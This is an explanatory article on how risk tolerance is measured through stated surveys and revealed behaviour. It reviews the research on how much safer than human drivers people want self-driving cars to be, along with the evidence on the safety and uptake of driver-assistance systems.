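# Stated versus revealed public tolerance for risk from automated systems

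## How is the risk that people accept measured?

Acceptable risk is the level of possible harm that people or a society will put up with in return for a benefit. Researchers have tried to measure it since the late 1960s, at first for technologies such as cars, aircraft and power stations. They can ask people what they would accept or look at what people already do, and the two methods often give different results.

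Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, asked 75 American adults about the dangers of everyday activities. Those who had just rated the risks said, on average, that motor vehicles would have to be nearly eight times safer to be acceptable. Yet almost everyone in the United States travels by car. Similarly, people tell survey researchers that self-driving cars, chatbots and medical AI must be far safer than humans, while millions use driver assistance, chatbots and AI health advice, though nobody has shown that these are that safe.

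Stated tolerance is the level of risk people say they would accept when asked in a survey or experiment. Revealed tolerance is the level researchers infer from what people use, buy or permit. For cars, the demand for an eightfold improvement is stated tolerance, and the daily drive to work is evidence of revealed tolerance.

Driver assistance systems steer, brake or accelerate, but a human driver must supervise them and remains responsible. An AI agent is an AI model that can act in software or on the internet to carry out tasks, as well as answer questions. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, within limits that protect others.

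Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, argued that people choose among courses of action and take the risks that come with them, rather than accepting or rejecting risks in isolation. A driver may accept extra danger to pass a slow car, yet put off a trip home until well after the bars close if waiting is only a minor inconvenience. The US Environmental Protection Agency reviewed the health risks Americans face and the standards that various institutions apply, and similarly found no fixed level of risk that was acceptable in all cases. Any figure for acceptable risk therefore applies only to a particular benefit and set of alternatives.

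### Inferring tolerance from accident records

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr published an article in *Science* that tried to combine risk and benefit in a single calculation, because he wanted criteria for national decisions about large technologies. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein write in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that Starr assumed society had already arrived, by trial and error, at an "essentially optimum" balance between the risks and benefits of any activity. If so, an analyst can infer the acceptable balance from existing statistics.

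For each activity, Starr estimated the number of deaths per person-hour of exposure and the yearly benefit per person in dollars. He measured the benefit of activities that people choose, such as skiing, by what participants spend on them. For those that people can hardly avoid, such as the electricity supply, he used the contribution to their income. He plotted each activity's risk against its benefit, drew one curve through the voluntary activities and another through the involuntary ones, and compared the curves.

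Starr drew two conclusions that people still cite. At the same level of benefit, the public seemed willing to accept risks from voluntary activities roughly 1,000 times greater than from involuntary ones. Accepted risk also seemed to rise with about the third power of benefit, so people could accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. Starr also suggested that people use the risk of dying from disease as a yardstick for other risks. He had noticed that car travel became almost universal as its death rate fell to around that level.

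Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, repeated the analysis with Starr's own data. For voluntary activities, they found that risk rose with benefit to the power of 1.8, where Starr had reported 3. The involuntary curve rested on four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had placed the natural hazards point arbitrarily, since natural hazards have no benefit to measure. When Otway and Cohen dropped it, the remaining three points gave a power of roughly 6. A doubling of benefit would therefore justify about three and a half times the risk under the refitted voluntary curve, and 64 times the risk under the involuntary one. The two refitted curves also cross, so there is no constant ratio of 1,000 between them.

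The dollar values were just as fragile. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person per year because he reasoned that national income would fall sharply without it. Otway and Cohen showed that an equally reasonable method, based on the output of the utility industry, gave about $100. If acceptable risk rises with the cube of benefit, this tenfold change in benefit corresponds to a thousandfold change in acceptable risk, which would be enough to move electricity from Starr's involuntary curve to his voluntary one.

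Starr had found further support for the third-power rule in mining, where accident rates rose steeply with wages. Otway and Cohen objected that most of a miner's wage pays for the work itself. After they subtracted $2.00 an hour for basic labor, the relationship between the remaining pay and the risk became roughly linear. They also offered another explanation for the spread of the car. Disposable income grew about fourfold after inflation while car travel grew about sevenfold, so many people may have started driving because they could now afford to.

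Otway and Cohen concluded that the results were "excessively sensitive" to the assumptions and the handling of data. They did not dismiss Starr's work, and they noted that he had attached proper caveats. They also thought that personal control and the chance to avoid a risk probably affect what people accept. The exact numbers do not hold up, and the figure of 1,000 in particular should not serve as a constant of human behavior.

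### Asking people directly

Doubts about Starr's assumptions led Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues to try a questionnaire, which they published in 1978. Their participants were 76 people from the Oregon League of Women Voters, a civic organization, and their spouses. The list of 30 activities and technologies was broad:

- **Transport:** bicycles, motorcycles, motor vehicles, railroads, commercial aviation and general aviation.
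- **Sport:** swimming, skiing, hunting, mountain climbing, and high school and college football.
- **Medicine:** contraceptives, prescription antibiotics, surgery, vaccinations and X-rays.
- **Dangerous work:** police work, fire fighting and large construction.
- **Household and farm products:** home appliances, power mowers, spray cans, food coloring, food preservatives and pesticides.
- **Everything else:** alcoholic beverages, smoking, handguns, electric power and nuclear power.

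One group rated the benefits to society and the other rated the risk of dying, each without considering the other factor. Participants sorted index cards into order, gave the lowest item a score of 10, and scored the rest in proportion, so an item with 20 times the risk of the lowest would get 200.

Both groups then judged whether each activity's present risk was too high, acceptable or lower than it needed to be. The instructions defined an acceptable level as one where more safety would not be worth what it would take to achieve. Anyone who found an activity too risky had to say how many times safer it should become. The researchers divided the perceived risk by that number to get an acceptable level. If an activity scored 50 for risk and people wanted it five times safer, its acceptable level was 10.

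In 1978, half of all judgments were that the activity should be safer, 40% that its risk was acceptable, and 10% that it could be riskier. These results fit poorly with Starr's idea of an optimum balance, because people living with such a balance should mostly have been content with it. Slovic and colleagues interpreted the results as a sign that people are not satisfied with how markets and regulators have balanced risks and benefits.

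In another respect the survey supported Starr, because people set a higher acceptable level of risk for activities they thought more beneficial. The correlations were weak, at 0.42 for those who had rated risks and 0.31 for those who had rated benefits, so benefit accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in acceptable risk. Other qualities of a hazard also mattered, including how much dread it evokes and how unfamiliar it is.

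Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the survey online in 2013, with the same 30 items and nearly the same wording. People ranked the risks in almost the same order as 35 years earlier, but they were much more satisfied with the level of risk. They judged an activity's risk acceptable in 66% of cases and said the activity should be safer in only 26%. Many of the activities had become safer, which may explain much of the shift. The samples also differed, since the Oregon group was unusually concerned about the environment. The new data no longer showed a link between benefit and acceptable risk.

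The answers about particular activities are harder to interpret. Handguns received the highest risk score, yet participants on average wanted almost no reduction in their risk. Skiing received a much lower score, but the participants who had rated risks wanted it 12 times safer. The eightfold demand for cars is also uncertain. It came from 33 people, and the 42 who had started by thinking about benefits wanted cars 4.7 times safer. The questionnaire described this as "a difficult, if not impossible, task". Surveys of this kind are better evidence that people want more safety than of how much more they want.

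### Putting a price on risk

Economists' standard measure is the value of a statistical life, which describes how much money people exchange for small changes in their chance of dying. The name is misleading, because it doesn't price any particular person's life.

Suppose two jobs are alike except that one pays $1,000 more a year and carries an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year. Dividing the extra pay by the extra risk gives

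$1,000 ÷ 0.0001 = $10,000,000.

Together, 10,000 workers in the riskier job receive an extra $10 million a year, and on average one more of them dies each year. The same division works for purchases. A buyer who pays $500 for a safety feature that lowers the chance of a fatal crash by 1 in 20,000 is also paying $10 million per statistical life.

The economists W. Kip Viscusi and Ted Gayer explain the reasoning behind the wage version in a 2002 article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. In a fully functioning labor market, workers receive enough extra pay to make them willing to bear the risk. Viscusi and Gayer add that misinformation about risks can prevent people from making good tradeoffs.

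Misinformation also distorts the measurement. Railton (1990), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis As A Source Of Information About Welfare*, explains that analysts defer to individual preferences because an informed person generally knows more about his or her own welfare than a group of experts does. Analysts consult scientists about probabilities rather than defer to people's beliefs. Wage studies can mix preferences with beliefs. If the workers in the example believed that their extra risk was only 1 in 20,000, they were demanding $20 million per statistical life. An analyst who divided their extra pay by the true risk would report half that.

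Wages are also difficult to use as a measure of accepted risk, because an analyst has to separate the pay for risk from everything else that affects wages. Otway and Cohen found that large coal mines generally paid more than small ones, even though the small mines had higher accident rates. Comparing only wages and accident rates would suggest that miners accept lower pay for more dangerous work. The pay for risk is also small, at no more than 10% of the total wage according to the wage-setting guides that Otway and Cohen consulted.

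### Choosing the unit

All of these methods need a measure of danger, and the choice of unit can reverse which of two activities ranks as more dangerous. In a made-up example with round numbers, car travel kills one traveler per 100 million miles, and air travel kills one per billion miles. The typical car trip is 10 miles at 30 miles an hour, and the typical flight is 1,000 miles at 500 miles an hour. A person makes 1,000 car trips and two flights a year.

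| Unit | Deaths by car | Deaths by aircraft | More dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per billion miles | 10 | 1 | Car, by 10 times |
| Per billion trips | 100 | 1,000 | Aircraft, by 10 times |
| Per billion hours | 300 | 500 | Aircraft, by 1.7 times |
| Per million people per year | 100 | 2 | Car, by 50 times |

Every row describes the same vehicles and travelers. Someone choosing between driving and flying to the same city needs the figure per mile. Someone deciding whether to make one more trip needs the figure per trip, and a health ministry comparing causes of death needs the figure per person per year.

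Starr measured risk in deaths per hour of exposure, which makes activities that take up few hours look more dangerous than a yearly measure would. A person lives with the electricity supply for all 8,760 hours of the year but may ski for only 40. If both carried the same yearly risk of death, skiing would look 219 times as dangerous per hour. Some of the gap between voluntary and involuntary risks could come from this difference in exposure time.

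For software, the natural unit of risk is often a single answer or task, which can make a widely used system look safe. A chatbot that gave dangerous advice once in a million answers would seem very safe to any one user. But if it produced a billion answers a day, it would give dangerous advice 1,000 times a day.

### What each method assumes

Users of Starr's method must assume that past accident records show what people wanted, and that people will want the same from new technologies. Survey researchers must assume that people can put a meaningful number on the safety they want, and would still want that level of safety if they had to pay for it. Economists who infer the value of a statistical life from wages must assume that workers know the risks, have other jobs to choose from, and receive extra pay for those risks that an analyst can separate from the rest of their wage.

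## How much safer than human drivers do people say self-driving cars must be?

In most surveys, people want self-driving cars to be clearly safer than human drivers, but how much safer depends heavily on the question. Surveys in China and South Korea suggest that the cars would have to be four to five times as safe. In an American survey, only 11% of people said they would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. In a recent British survey, more than half of respondents said they would use a car only slightly safer than a careful human driver.

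### Comparing the death rates that people accept

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China. One group rated the risks of human driving, and a separate group rated the same risks in a world of self-driving cars. They did not ask either group how much safer a self-driving car should be. Liu, Wang and Vincent (2020), in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea and compared the two countries.

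Interviewers approached people in places such as parks, bus stations and shopping malls. Participants first read statistics on road deaths and injuries in their own country, the United States and the world. Those in the self-driving groups also read a description of the cars and learned that they would provide daily transport in the future. Everyone then rated eight death rates, from one death a year per 1,000 people down to one per 10 million, as "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept". The researchers counted only "easy to accept" and "fully accept" as acceptance.

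Fewer people accept a risk as it becomes more frequent, and the researchers fitted a logarithmic curve to each group's answers. The curves for South Korea were

Human driving: share accepting = −0.121 × ln(death rate) − 0.891

Self-driving: share accepting = −0.096 × ln(death rate) − 0.752

where the death rate is in deaths per person per year. To find the rate that half of the people accept, one sets the share to 0.5 and solves for the death rate. The answer is about 10 deaths per million people a year for human driving and 2.2 for self-driving. Self-driving cars would therefore have to be about 4.5 times as safe as human drivers to satisfy the same share of Koreans. In China, half of the participants accepted 2.1 deaths per million from human driving and 0.5 from self-driving, so the ratio was about 4.2.

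The required ratio rises with the share of people who must accept self-driving cars. For 30% acceptance, the cars had to be 3.0 times as safe as human drivers in South Korea and 3.3 times as safe in China. For 80% acceptance, they had to be 8.7 times as safe in South Korea and 6.4 times as safe in China. "Four to five times" summarizes this whole range, and the highest figures are the least reliable. The fitted curve puts 80% acceptance among Chinese participants at 7.5 deaths per billion people a year, which is one-thirteenth of the lowest rate anyone rated.

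People also wanted less extra safety when the harm was less serious. For accidents that damaged only property, the average ratio was 3.5 in both countries. For injuries, it was 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China.

All of these ratios come from a fairly small difference of opinion. At the same death rate, the share of people who accepted the risk was only about 12 percentage points lower for self-driving cars than for human drivers. That gap produces a ratio of four or five because acceptance rose slowly as the death rate fell. In the Korean self-driving group, a tenfold cut in deaths raised acceptance by only about 22 points. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people struggle with very small numbers. If participants saw little difference between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, the method exaggerates how much extra safety they wanted.

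In a more direct check, Liu and colleagues also asked 120 young Koreans to imagine a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average human driver. They compared the answers with those of 137 students who had imagined a taxi driver of average safety in an earlier experiment on trust and emotion. Both groups rated the acceptability of the risk at about 4.6 out of 10 and were about equally willing to ride. In the earlier experiment, a self-driving taxi only as safe as the average driver had scored 4.0. These results are consistent with people demanding that self-driving cars be five times as safe, but they don't show that people need that much, because nobody rated a taxi two or three times as safe.

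### How far today's roads fall short

At the time of the survey, South Korea had 85 road deaths per million people a year. Half of the Korean participants would accept no more than 2.2 from self-driving cars, so the cars would have to be about 38 times safer than the country's existing traffic. Quoted alone, that number makes Koreans look extremely wary of automation. But it combines two separate demands:

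| | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Actual road deaths per million people a year | 85 | 188 |
| Deaths that half of people accept from human driving | 10 | 2.1 |
| Deaths that half of people accept from self-driving | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Shortfall for driving in general | 8.5 times | 89.5 times |
| Extra demand on automation | 4.5 times | 4.2 times |
| Total shortfall | about 38 times | about 376 times |

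To meet the Korean respondents' own standard, human driving would have to be 8.5 times safer than it was. They required self-driving cars to be 4.5 times safer than that, or about 38 times safer than existing human driving (8.5 × 4.5). In China, human driving would have to be nearly 90 times safer to meet respondents' standard, and they required self-driving cars to be another 4.2 times safer.

Liu, Yang and Xu proposed two standards for self-driving cars from the Chinese data. Cars four to five times as safe as human drivers would be "tolerable", and cars about 100 times safer than current traffic would be "broadly acceptable". ASIS International's *Risks of the New Ride* puts the stricter standard at about 0.17 deaths per 100,000 people, which is close to the risk of rail travel and commercial aviation. Most of that hundredfold demand comes from people's dissatisfaction with ordinary driving,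 so it doesn't measure how much they distrust machines.

The fitted curves also give a rough estimate of how many people accept the current risk of dying on the road. At South Korea's actual death rate, about 24% of people are predicted to accept the risk from human driving and 15% the same risk from self-driving. In China, the shares are about 14% and 8%. Yet roughly three-quarters of the participants in the two countries held a driver's license. Liu and colleagues explain that people have to tolerate more risk than they call acceptable if they want the benefits of cars. The answer options probably also widened the gap between stated acceptance and driving, because the researchers counted "hard to accept" as a refusal, though someone who gives that answer may still drive to work every morning.

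Participants in both countries said they would accept so few road deaths that a government applying their figures literally could not permit human driving. The ratio between the deaths they accepted from human driving and from self-driving cars looks more useful, because it was almost the same in both countries. This was despite Chinese participants accepting only about a fifth as many deaths from human driving as Korean participants did, although Chinese roads were more than twice as deadly. However, neither sample was representative of its country, and the participants had never ridden in a self-driving car.

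### Drivers who think they are better than average

Most people rate themselves above average at many things, including driving, which psychologists call the better-than-average effect. Bonnefon, in *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?*, explains why this could hold back self-driving cars. If a car has nine accidents for every ten that average drivers have, an average driver would be safer letting it drive, but a much better driver would be less safe. So people who overestimate their own driving could turn down a car that would make them safer, and their choice would be rational given what they believe.

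Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, tested the idea on a nationally representative sample of Americans. In their first study, 1,745 people answered all the key questions. Half were asked to imagine that Uber and Lyft offered self-driving cars, and the other half that the companies used data from drivers' cars to work out how safe each human driver was. Everyone used a slider from 0% to 100% to show how much safer than the average human driver the car or driver would have to be before they would ride. The researchers explained that a driver who was 50% safer would avoid half the accidents that average drivers have, and one who was 100% safer would avoid them all.

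The researchers chose this scale partly because RAND Corporation policy analysts had used it to estimate how many lives self-driving cars would save if governments allowed them once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average driver. Only 11% of respondents said they would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer.

Respondents also estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The median answer was 66%, which implies being about three times as safe as the average driver. According to Bonnefon, 93% thought they were at least 10% safer than average. People who rated their own driving as safer also wanted safer cars. Those who considered themselves 10% to 50% safer than average wanted a car that was 50% safer, while those who answered 70% to 95% wanted it to eliminate around 90% of accidents.

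Some of this link may arise because people answered both questions on the same kind of slider, one after the other. In a later experiment by the same researchers, a warning about overconfidence lowered people's ratings of themselves but had no clear effect on how safe they demanded self-driving cars be.

Participants in the first study could not rate themselves worse than average on the slider, so in a second study Shariff and colleagues asked 896 Americans what percentage of US drivers they were safer than. The median answer was 76%. Over 80% placed themselves in the safer half, which can't be true of a representative sample, and 5% gave themselves the score reserved for the best driver in the country.

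As in South Korea and China, respondents also set high standards for human drivers, so a large part of the demand was not specific to automation. In the experiment with the warning about overconfidence, the 1,925 participants on average wanted a human driver to be safer than 68% of drivers and a self-driving car to be safer than 79%. The preference reversed at the bottom of the scale, where 19 people in the second study would ride in a self-driving car that ranked among the worst drivers in the country but only one would accept such a human driver. Shariff and colleagues suspect that some of the 19 were enthusiasts who wanted to try the technology whatever its record.

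Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, surveyed an online sample of US drivers. Most said a self-driving car would have to be safer than they believed themselves to be before they would feel reasonably safe riding in it, buy one, or allow such cars on public roads.

The better-than-average effect can explain the answers about riding and buying, but it does not explain the answer about public roads well. Suppose a woman believes she is an excellent driver and plans to keep driving herself. Her own risk falls if a self-driving car that is slightly safer than average replaces an average driver in the next lane. Her skill gives her no reason to keep that car off the road, so Nees's respondents must have had other objections or approached all three questions the same way.

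### "Four times as safe" and "safer than 75% of drivers"

A car that is *k* times as safe as the average driver has 1/*k* as many accidents, a reduction of 1 − 1/*k*. A car four times as safe has 75% fewer accidents, and one five times as safe has 80% fewer. Claims Journal's *Survey* (2018) used this conversion to report the Chinese result as a cut in traffic deaths of at least 75%. Conversely, a car with 10% fewer accidents is about 1.1 times as safe, and one with 90% fewer is 10 times as safe.

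Extreme demands look modest on a percentage scale. Moving the slider from 80% to 90% doubles the required safety, and moving it from 90% to 95% doubles it again. At 100%, the car must never have an accident. A respondent who moves the slider slightly higher out of caution may not mean to demand a car that is twice as safe.

"Safer than 75% of drivers" is a different quantity, because it describes a rank. To convert it into accidents, one has to know how much drivers differ from one another. Consider two imaginary countries with 100 drivers each and the same average accident rate:

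| Accidents per driver per decade | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Safest 25 drivers | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Middle 50 drivers | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Riskiest 25 drivers | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Average | 1.0 | 1.0 |

To be safer than 75 of the 100 drivers in country A, a car must have fewer than 0.6 accidents per decade, which is more than 40% below the average. In country B, it only has to be slightly better than average. A car with 75% fewer accidents than average would be safer than every driver in both countries.

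The example also shows why Shariff and colleagues needed the ranking question to demonstrate overconfidence. In country A, 75 of the 100 drivers have fewer accidents than average, because a few very dangerous drivers push the average up. Most drivers could therefore be right to say that they have fewer accidents than average, but no more than half can be right to rank themselves in the safer half, however risk is spread among them.

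Respondents probably confused the two quantities. Shariff and colleagues think that many people in their first study may have read the accident scale as a ranking. If so, the median respondent was claiming to be safer than about two-thirds of drivers, which is a much smaller claim than being three times as safe as the average.

The second study's question also mixed the measures. It asked how much safer than the average human a car would have to be before people would buy one, and gave examples in terms of the lifetime chance of dying in a crash. People answered by completing a sentence about riding in a car that was safer than a certain percentage of drivers. The top of the scale was labeled "Only if it were 100% safe", which is a demand for perfection rather than a rank. The examples were also inconsistent. A car that was "50% safer" halved the risk, from 1 in 600 to 1 in 1,200, but one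 that was "10% safer" lowered it to 1 in 660, when a 10% cut would give about 1 in 667.

These problems make it unwise to convert the American answers into exact multiples of human safety. The broader finding that few people would accept a marginal improvement still holds, because a low answer is low on either reading of the scale.

### Higher and lower demands in Britain

For *Driverless Futures?* (2022), Tennant, Stares and colleagues surveyed 4,860 people in Britain in late 2021 and asked them to choose from verbal descriptions of how safe self-driving vehicles should be. About 61% chose either "much safer than the safest human driver" or "never causing a serious collision". Another 18% said the vehicles should be as safe as the average human driver or that it didn't matter.

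Of the 18%, 76% were uncomfortable with the idea of riding in a self-driving vehicle. Many had dismissed the idea in their own words earlier in the survey, and Tennant and colleagues describe the group as unengaged and disenchanted. A smaller survey in the United States found a similar disenchanted group. The people with the most positive views of the technology were more likely than others to demand a high level of safety. A low answer to this kind of question is therefore weak evidence that a person tolerates the risk, and someone who gives a high answer may still be willing to ride.

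The consultancy DG Cities found apparently lower demands when it described cars of different safety levels to a representative sample of 1,000 people in the UK in December 2024. Suraci, in *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, reports how many would use each one:

| Safety of the car compared with a competent and careful human driver | Would use it |
|---|---|
| Slightly less safe | 3.7% |
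| As safe | 36.8% |
| Slightly safer | 56.5% |
| Much safer | about 75% |

The results probably differ from those of the 2021 survey partly because the questions differed. People lose nothing by asking for perfection when they say how safe a car *should* be. More of them accept a lower level of safety when deciding whether they would use a particular car, since they can weigh its safety against its convenience.

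DG Cities took its comparison with a "competent and careful" driver from British policy. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes workshops on this standard with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. Most thought it unacceptable for a self-driving vehicle to be only as safe as an average driver, and they accepted the legal standard only once they understood that it was higher.

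Before that explanation, people understood the phrase differently. Most drivers in the workshops thought that the majority of motorists were already careful and competent, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester agreed. Suraci's respondents may have been just as divided. If they pictured an ordinary motorist, more than half of them would use a car only slightly safer than average, a far more lenient standard than the American result. But they may have been asking for about as much as the Americans if they pictured one of the best drivers in the country.

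DG Cities also asked what would make people support the widespread use of self-driving vehicles. In a February 2025 survey, support almost doubled if the vehicles would reduce deaths and serious injuries on UK roads by 10% rather than leave them unchanged. Electronic Specifier's *Drivers lack proper ADAS understanding with new purchases* reports that even a 5% reduction raised support from under half to nearly three-quarters. These results suggest that many people will support the technology for a small improvement, but the percentages refer to total deaths and serious injuries nationally, not the safety of each car. If self-driving cars did a tenth of all driving, they would have to be twice as safe as the drivers they replaced to cut the total by 5%.

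In the December 2024 survey, 92% of people underestimated the number of deaths and serious injuries on UK roads. The average guess was 11,402, while the actual number in 2023 was 29,711. If self-driving cars halved that number, about 14,900 people would still be killed or seriously injured each year, which is more than the average guess for the current total. A promise to be "safer than human drivers" may sound less impressive to people who greatly overestimate how safe human drivers are. The Chinese and Korean participants, by contrast, had read the official statistics before they answered.

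*Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) notes that researchers have studied people's views of human drivers much less than their views of automated ones. This gap matters because people on the same roads can judge human drivers very differently. In one study the paper describes, pedestrians and cyclists viewed automated vehicles more favorably than regular drivers did.

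*Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a like-for-like human baseline as difficult to construct, even with good statistics. For example, the average accident rate includes accidents involving drunk drivers, old cars and icy roads, while a self-driving car may be new and operate only in good weather.

In spring 2026, Stewart's *Acceptance of Self-Driving Vehicles in the United States* still listed the public's expectations of safety and reliability among the gaps in research. Stewart asked Americans to choose between packages of safety features rather than name a safety threshold. Their choices depended mainly on how often the car would ask a human to take over and how it would warn the driver of a system failure. How the car would protect its occupants after a failure was not a primary factor.

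## What risks do people accept from driver assistance and driverless taxis?

The surveys asked mostly about hypothetical cars, but people can now use two real kinds of automation. Tesla has 1.74 million active subscriptions to a driver assistance system, and the taxi company Waymo gives more than 500,000 driverless rides a week. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so riding in one is consistent with demanding that self-driving cars be very safe. The use of driver assistance is harder to reconcile with the surveys, because it has spread widely without good evidence that it prevents crashes.

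### How many people use driver assistance?

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, can handle merges and traffic lights, but the driver still has to supervise it. *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (苏, 2026), a Chinese account of Tesla's results for the third quarter of 2026, reports that active FSD subscriptions had grown by 67% in a year and that more than 75% of the new cars Tesla delivered in North America came with a subscription. Three months earlier, the share was just over 55%, according to Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026).

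Tesla has delivered more than 10 million cars, so there is roughly one subscription for every six cars. The share is probably higher among owners who could subscribe, because some of those cars are no longer on the road and others are in countries that don't allow the system.

Tesla's subscription count doesn't show how often people use the software. It includes people who paid up front as well as monthly subscribers, but excludes free trials, so someone who bought the software and rarely turns it on may still be counted. Tesla takes this definition from the pay award of its chief executive, Elon Musk, and InsideEVs reports that one of the award's targets is 10 million subscriptions.

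Mileage is a closer measure of what people do, and it shows that Tesla customers use the supervised system they paid for. They had driven 6 billion miles with it by October 2025, according to VectorShift's summary of Tesla's earnings call that month. By autumn 2026, more than 100,000 users in nine EU countries had driven over 160 million kilometers with it, or about 1,600 kilometers each.

Uptake has jumped recently partly because Tesla changed what it offers. The Next Web's *Tesla's self-driving software is selling faster than ever* explains that the company has discontinued Autopilot, its more basic system. New cars now come with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts speed to the traffic ahead, and buyers who want the car to steer as well must add FSD. Some of them might have been content with Autopilot, so the 75% figure overstates how many buyers would choose FSD if Tesla still sold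 Autopilot.

Much less data is available on rival systems. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers, reports that more than half of the new models on sale in 2023 offered partial automation (its term for systems that control steering and speed together) as standard or as an option (IIHS, 2024). Most drivers who have such a system switch it on only occasionally. Millions of people may own cars with these features, but their exposure to the systems is far lower than ownership figures suggest.

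### Do cars with driver assistance crash less?

IIHS's *Advanced driver assistance* cites a study in which forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking together cut rear-end crashes in half. These features activate only when a crash is likely, whereas partial automation controls the car continuously. Manufacturers usually sell the two together, so researchers have to find out whether partial automation prevents any crashes that the emergency features alone would not.

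The Highway Loss Data Institute, a sister organization of IIHS, compared insurance claims for cars with different driver assistance features. Among Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019, cars with collision warning and emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property. Adding Nissan's partial automation system, ProPILOT Assist, brought no further reduction. Among BMW and Mini cars from 2013 to 2017, those with the emergency features had 13% fewer such claims, and those that also had adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer. Adding BMW's partial automation system brought no statistically significant further reduction.

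Partial automation could make highway driving safer without the benefit showing up in insurance claims. Claims don't record what kind of road the car was on, and many come from minor low-speed collisions in places where nobody would use partial automation.

*Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) studied only the crashes that the systems might prevent. It used police reports from 17 states to count rear-end and lane-departure crashes on interstates, freeways and expressways. It estimated mileage from odometer readings and adjusted for the state and the driver's age and gender.

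In the initial results, Nissan Rogues with warning and emergency braking had a rear-end crash rate 49% lower than Rogues with no crash avoidance features. The rate was 54% lower for Rogues that also had adaptive cruise control, and 62% lower for those with ProPILOT Assist. The last two figures imply that cars with ProPILOT Assist had about 17% fewer rear-end crashes than those with only adaptive cruise control and the emergency features.

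Cicchino then repeated the analysis on roads with speed limits of 35 miles an hour or less. Drivers rarely use ProPILOT Assist there, and below 37 miles an hour it can keep the car centered in its lane only when following another vehicle. If the system were preventing the crashes, the advantage should have shrunk on these roads, but it was just as large. Something else about the cars or their owners must have caused much of it.

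Headlights are one possible explanation for the difference in crash rates between Rogues with and without ProPILOT Assist. Many Rogues of those years had headlights that IIHS rated poor, while those with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have better ones, and the difference in crash rates was greatest in the dark. For BMW, Cicchino could examine only lane-departure crashes, because the cars with partial automation also had a better emergency braking system. There was no significant reduction in those crashes on any type of road.

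Studies of General Motors' Super Cruise system are also mixed. Cicchino describes one that found no meaningful difference in highway crash risk between cars with and without it. Another found that Cadillac drivers braked hard less often when Super Cruise was on than when they were driving themselves. Less frequent hard braking could eventually mean fewer crashes, but that is an inference.

David Harkey, the president of IIHS, concluded that partial automation is "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". This is a reasonable summary of the evidence on the Nissan and BMW systems, but the researchers did not know whether the systems were on when the cars crashed. The cars were also five to 11 years old when IIHS published the results. Tesla's current software is very different, and could be safer or more dangerous than those systems.

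InsideEVs reports that FSD faces multiple investigations, complaints and lawsuits. Investigations can uncover a dangerous defect, but they don't measure how many crashes the system causes or prevents per mile. To estimate that, researchers would need to know when drivers had the system on and compare those miles with similar miles driven without it.

### Why can a manufacturer's own figures mislead?

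Carmakers often have the missing information about when a system was on, and some publish crash rates based on it. The most obvious problem with such comparisons is road type. In 2021, Americans drove 26% of their miles on interstates, but only 10% of crashes happened there. The other 74% of miles accounted for 90% of crashes. Per mile, the other roads therefore had about 3.2 times as many crashes:

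(90 ÷ 74) ÷ (10 ÷ 26) ≈ 3.2

A driver assistance system that had no effect on safety would still look 3.2 times as safe as a human in a simple comparison if drivers used it only on interstates and drove themselves everywhere else. That is most of the four- or fivefold improvement people ask for in surveys. Cicchino cites a study by Goodall that adjusted Tesla's published crash rates for the amount of freeway driving and found that the rates with and without Autopilot were closer together than Tesla had reported.

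Crash records also depend on who drives the cars. Young drivers crash more than middle-aged ones, so a manufacturer with few young customers will have a good record against the national average even if its software prevents no crashes. New cars also have better brakes, headlights and emergency systems than the average car on the road. A fair comparison would match drivers by age and cars by equipment, as Cicchino tried to do.

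Human takeovers create a different problem. Suppose a system makes one mistake every 10,000 miles that would cause a crash, and an attentive driver corrects 99 of every 100 mistakes. The car will then crash once every million miles. That rate is a fair measure of the system and driver together, but without the driver there would be 100 times as many crashes. A good record under supervision is therefore weak evidence that a car could safely drive itself. The analyst also has to decide whether to count the system or the human as driving if a crash happens a few seconds after the driver takes over.

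### Do drivers understand what they are using?

The safety of a supervised system depends on drivers staying alert, which becomes harder as the system works better. IIHS warns that partial automation can bore drivers and give them a false sense of security, so they stop paying attention. Cicchino cites several studies in which members of the public, and sometimes owners, overestimated what the systems could do. Some consumers also consider partial automation a safety feature.

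Tesla's marketing may add to the confusion. In July 2026 the company began letting customers view and share their "Self-Driving Stats", which it said would make the system more social. In a footnote to the document describing this feature, Tesla says that the driver must actively supervise and that the system does not make the car autonomous.

These misunderstandings make it harder to infer tolerance for risk from use. Some drivers know that nobody has shown the system to be safer, but accept the risk because the system makes a long commute less tiring. Subscription counts don't distinguish them from drivers who believe the system is already much safer than a human, and who therefore aren't knowingly accepting any extra risk.

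Bystander risk is the risk that a system imposes on people who did not choose to use it, such as a cyclist in front of a Tesla whose driver has stopped watching the road. Subscription figures cannot show whether bystanders accept that risk.

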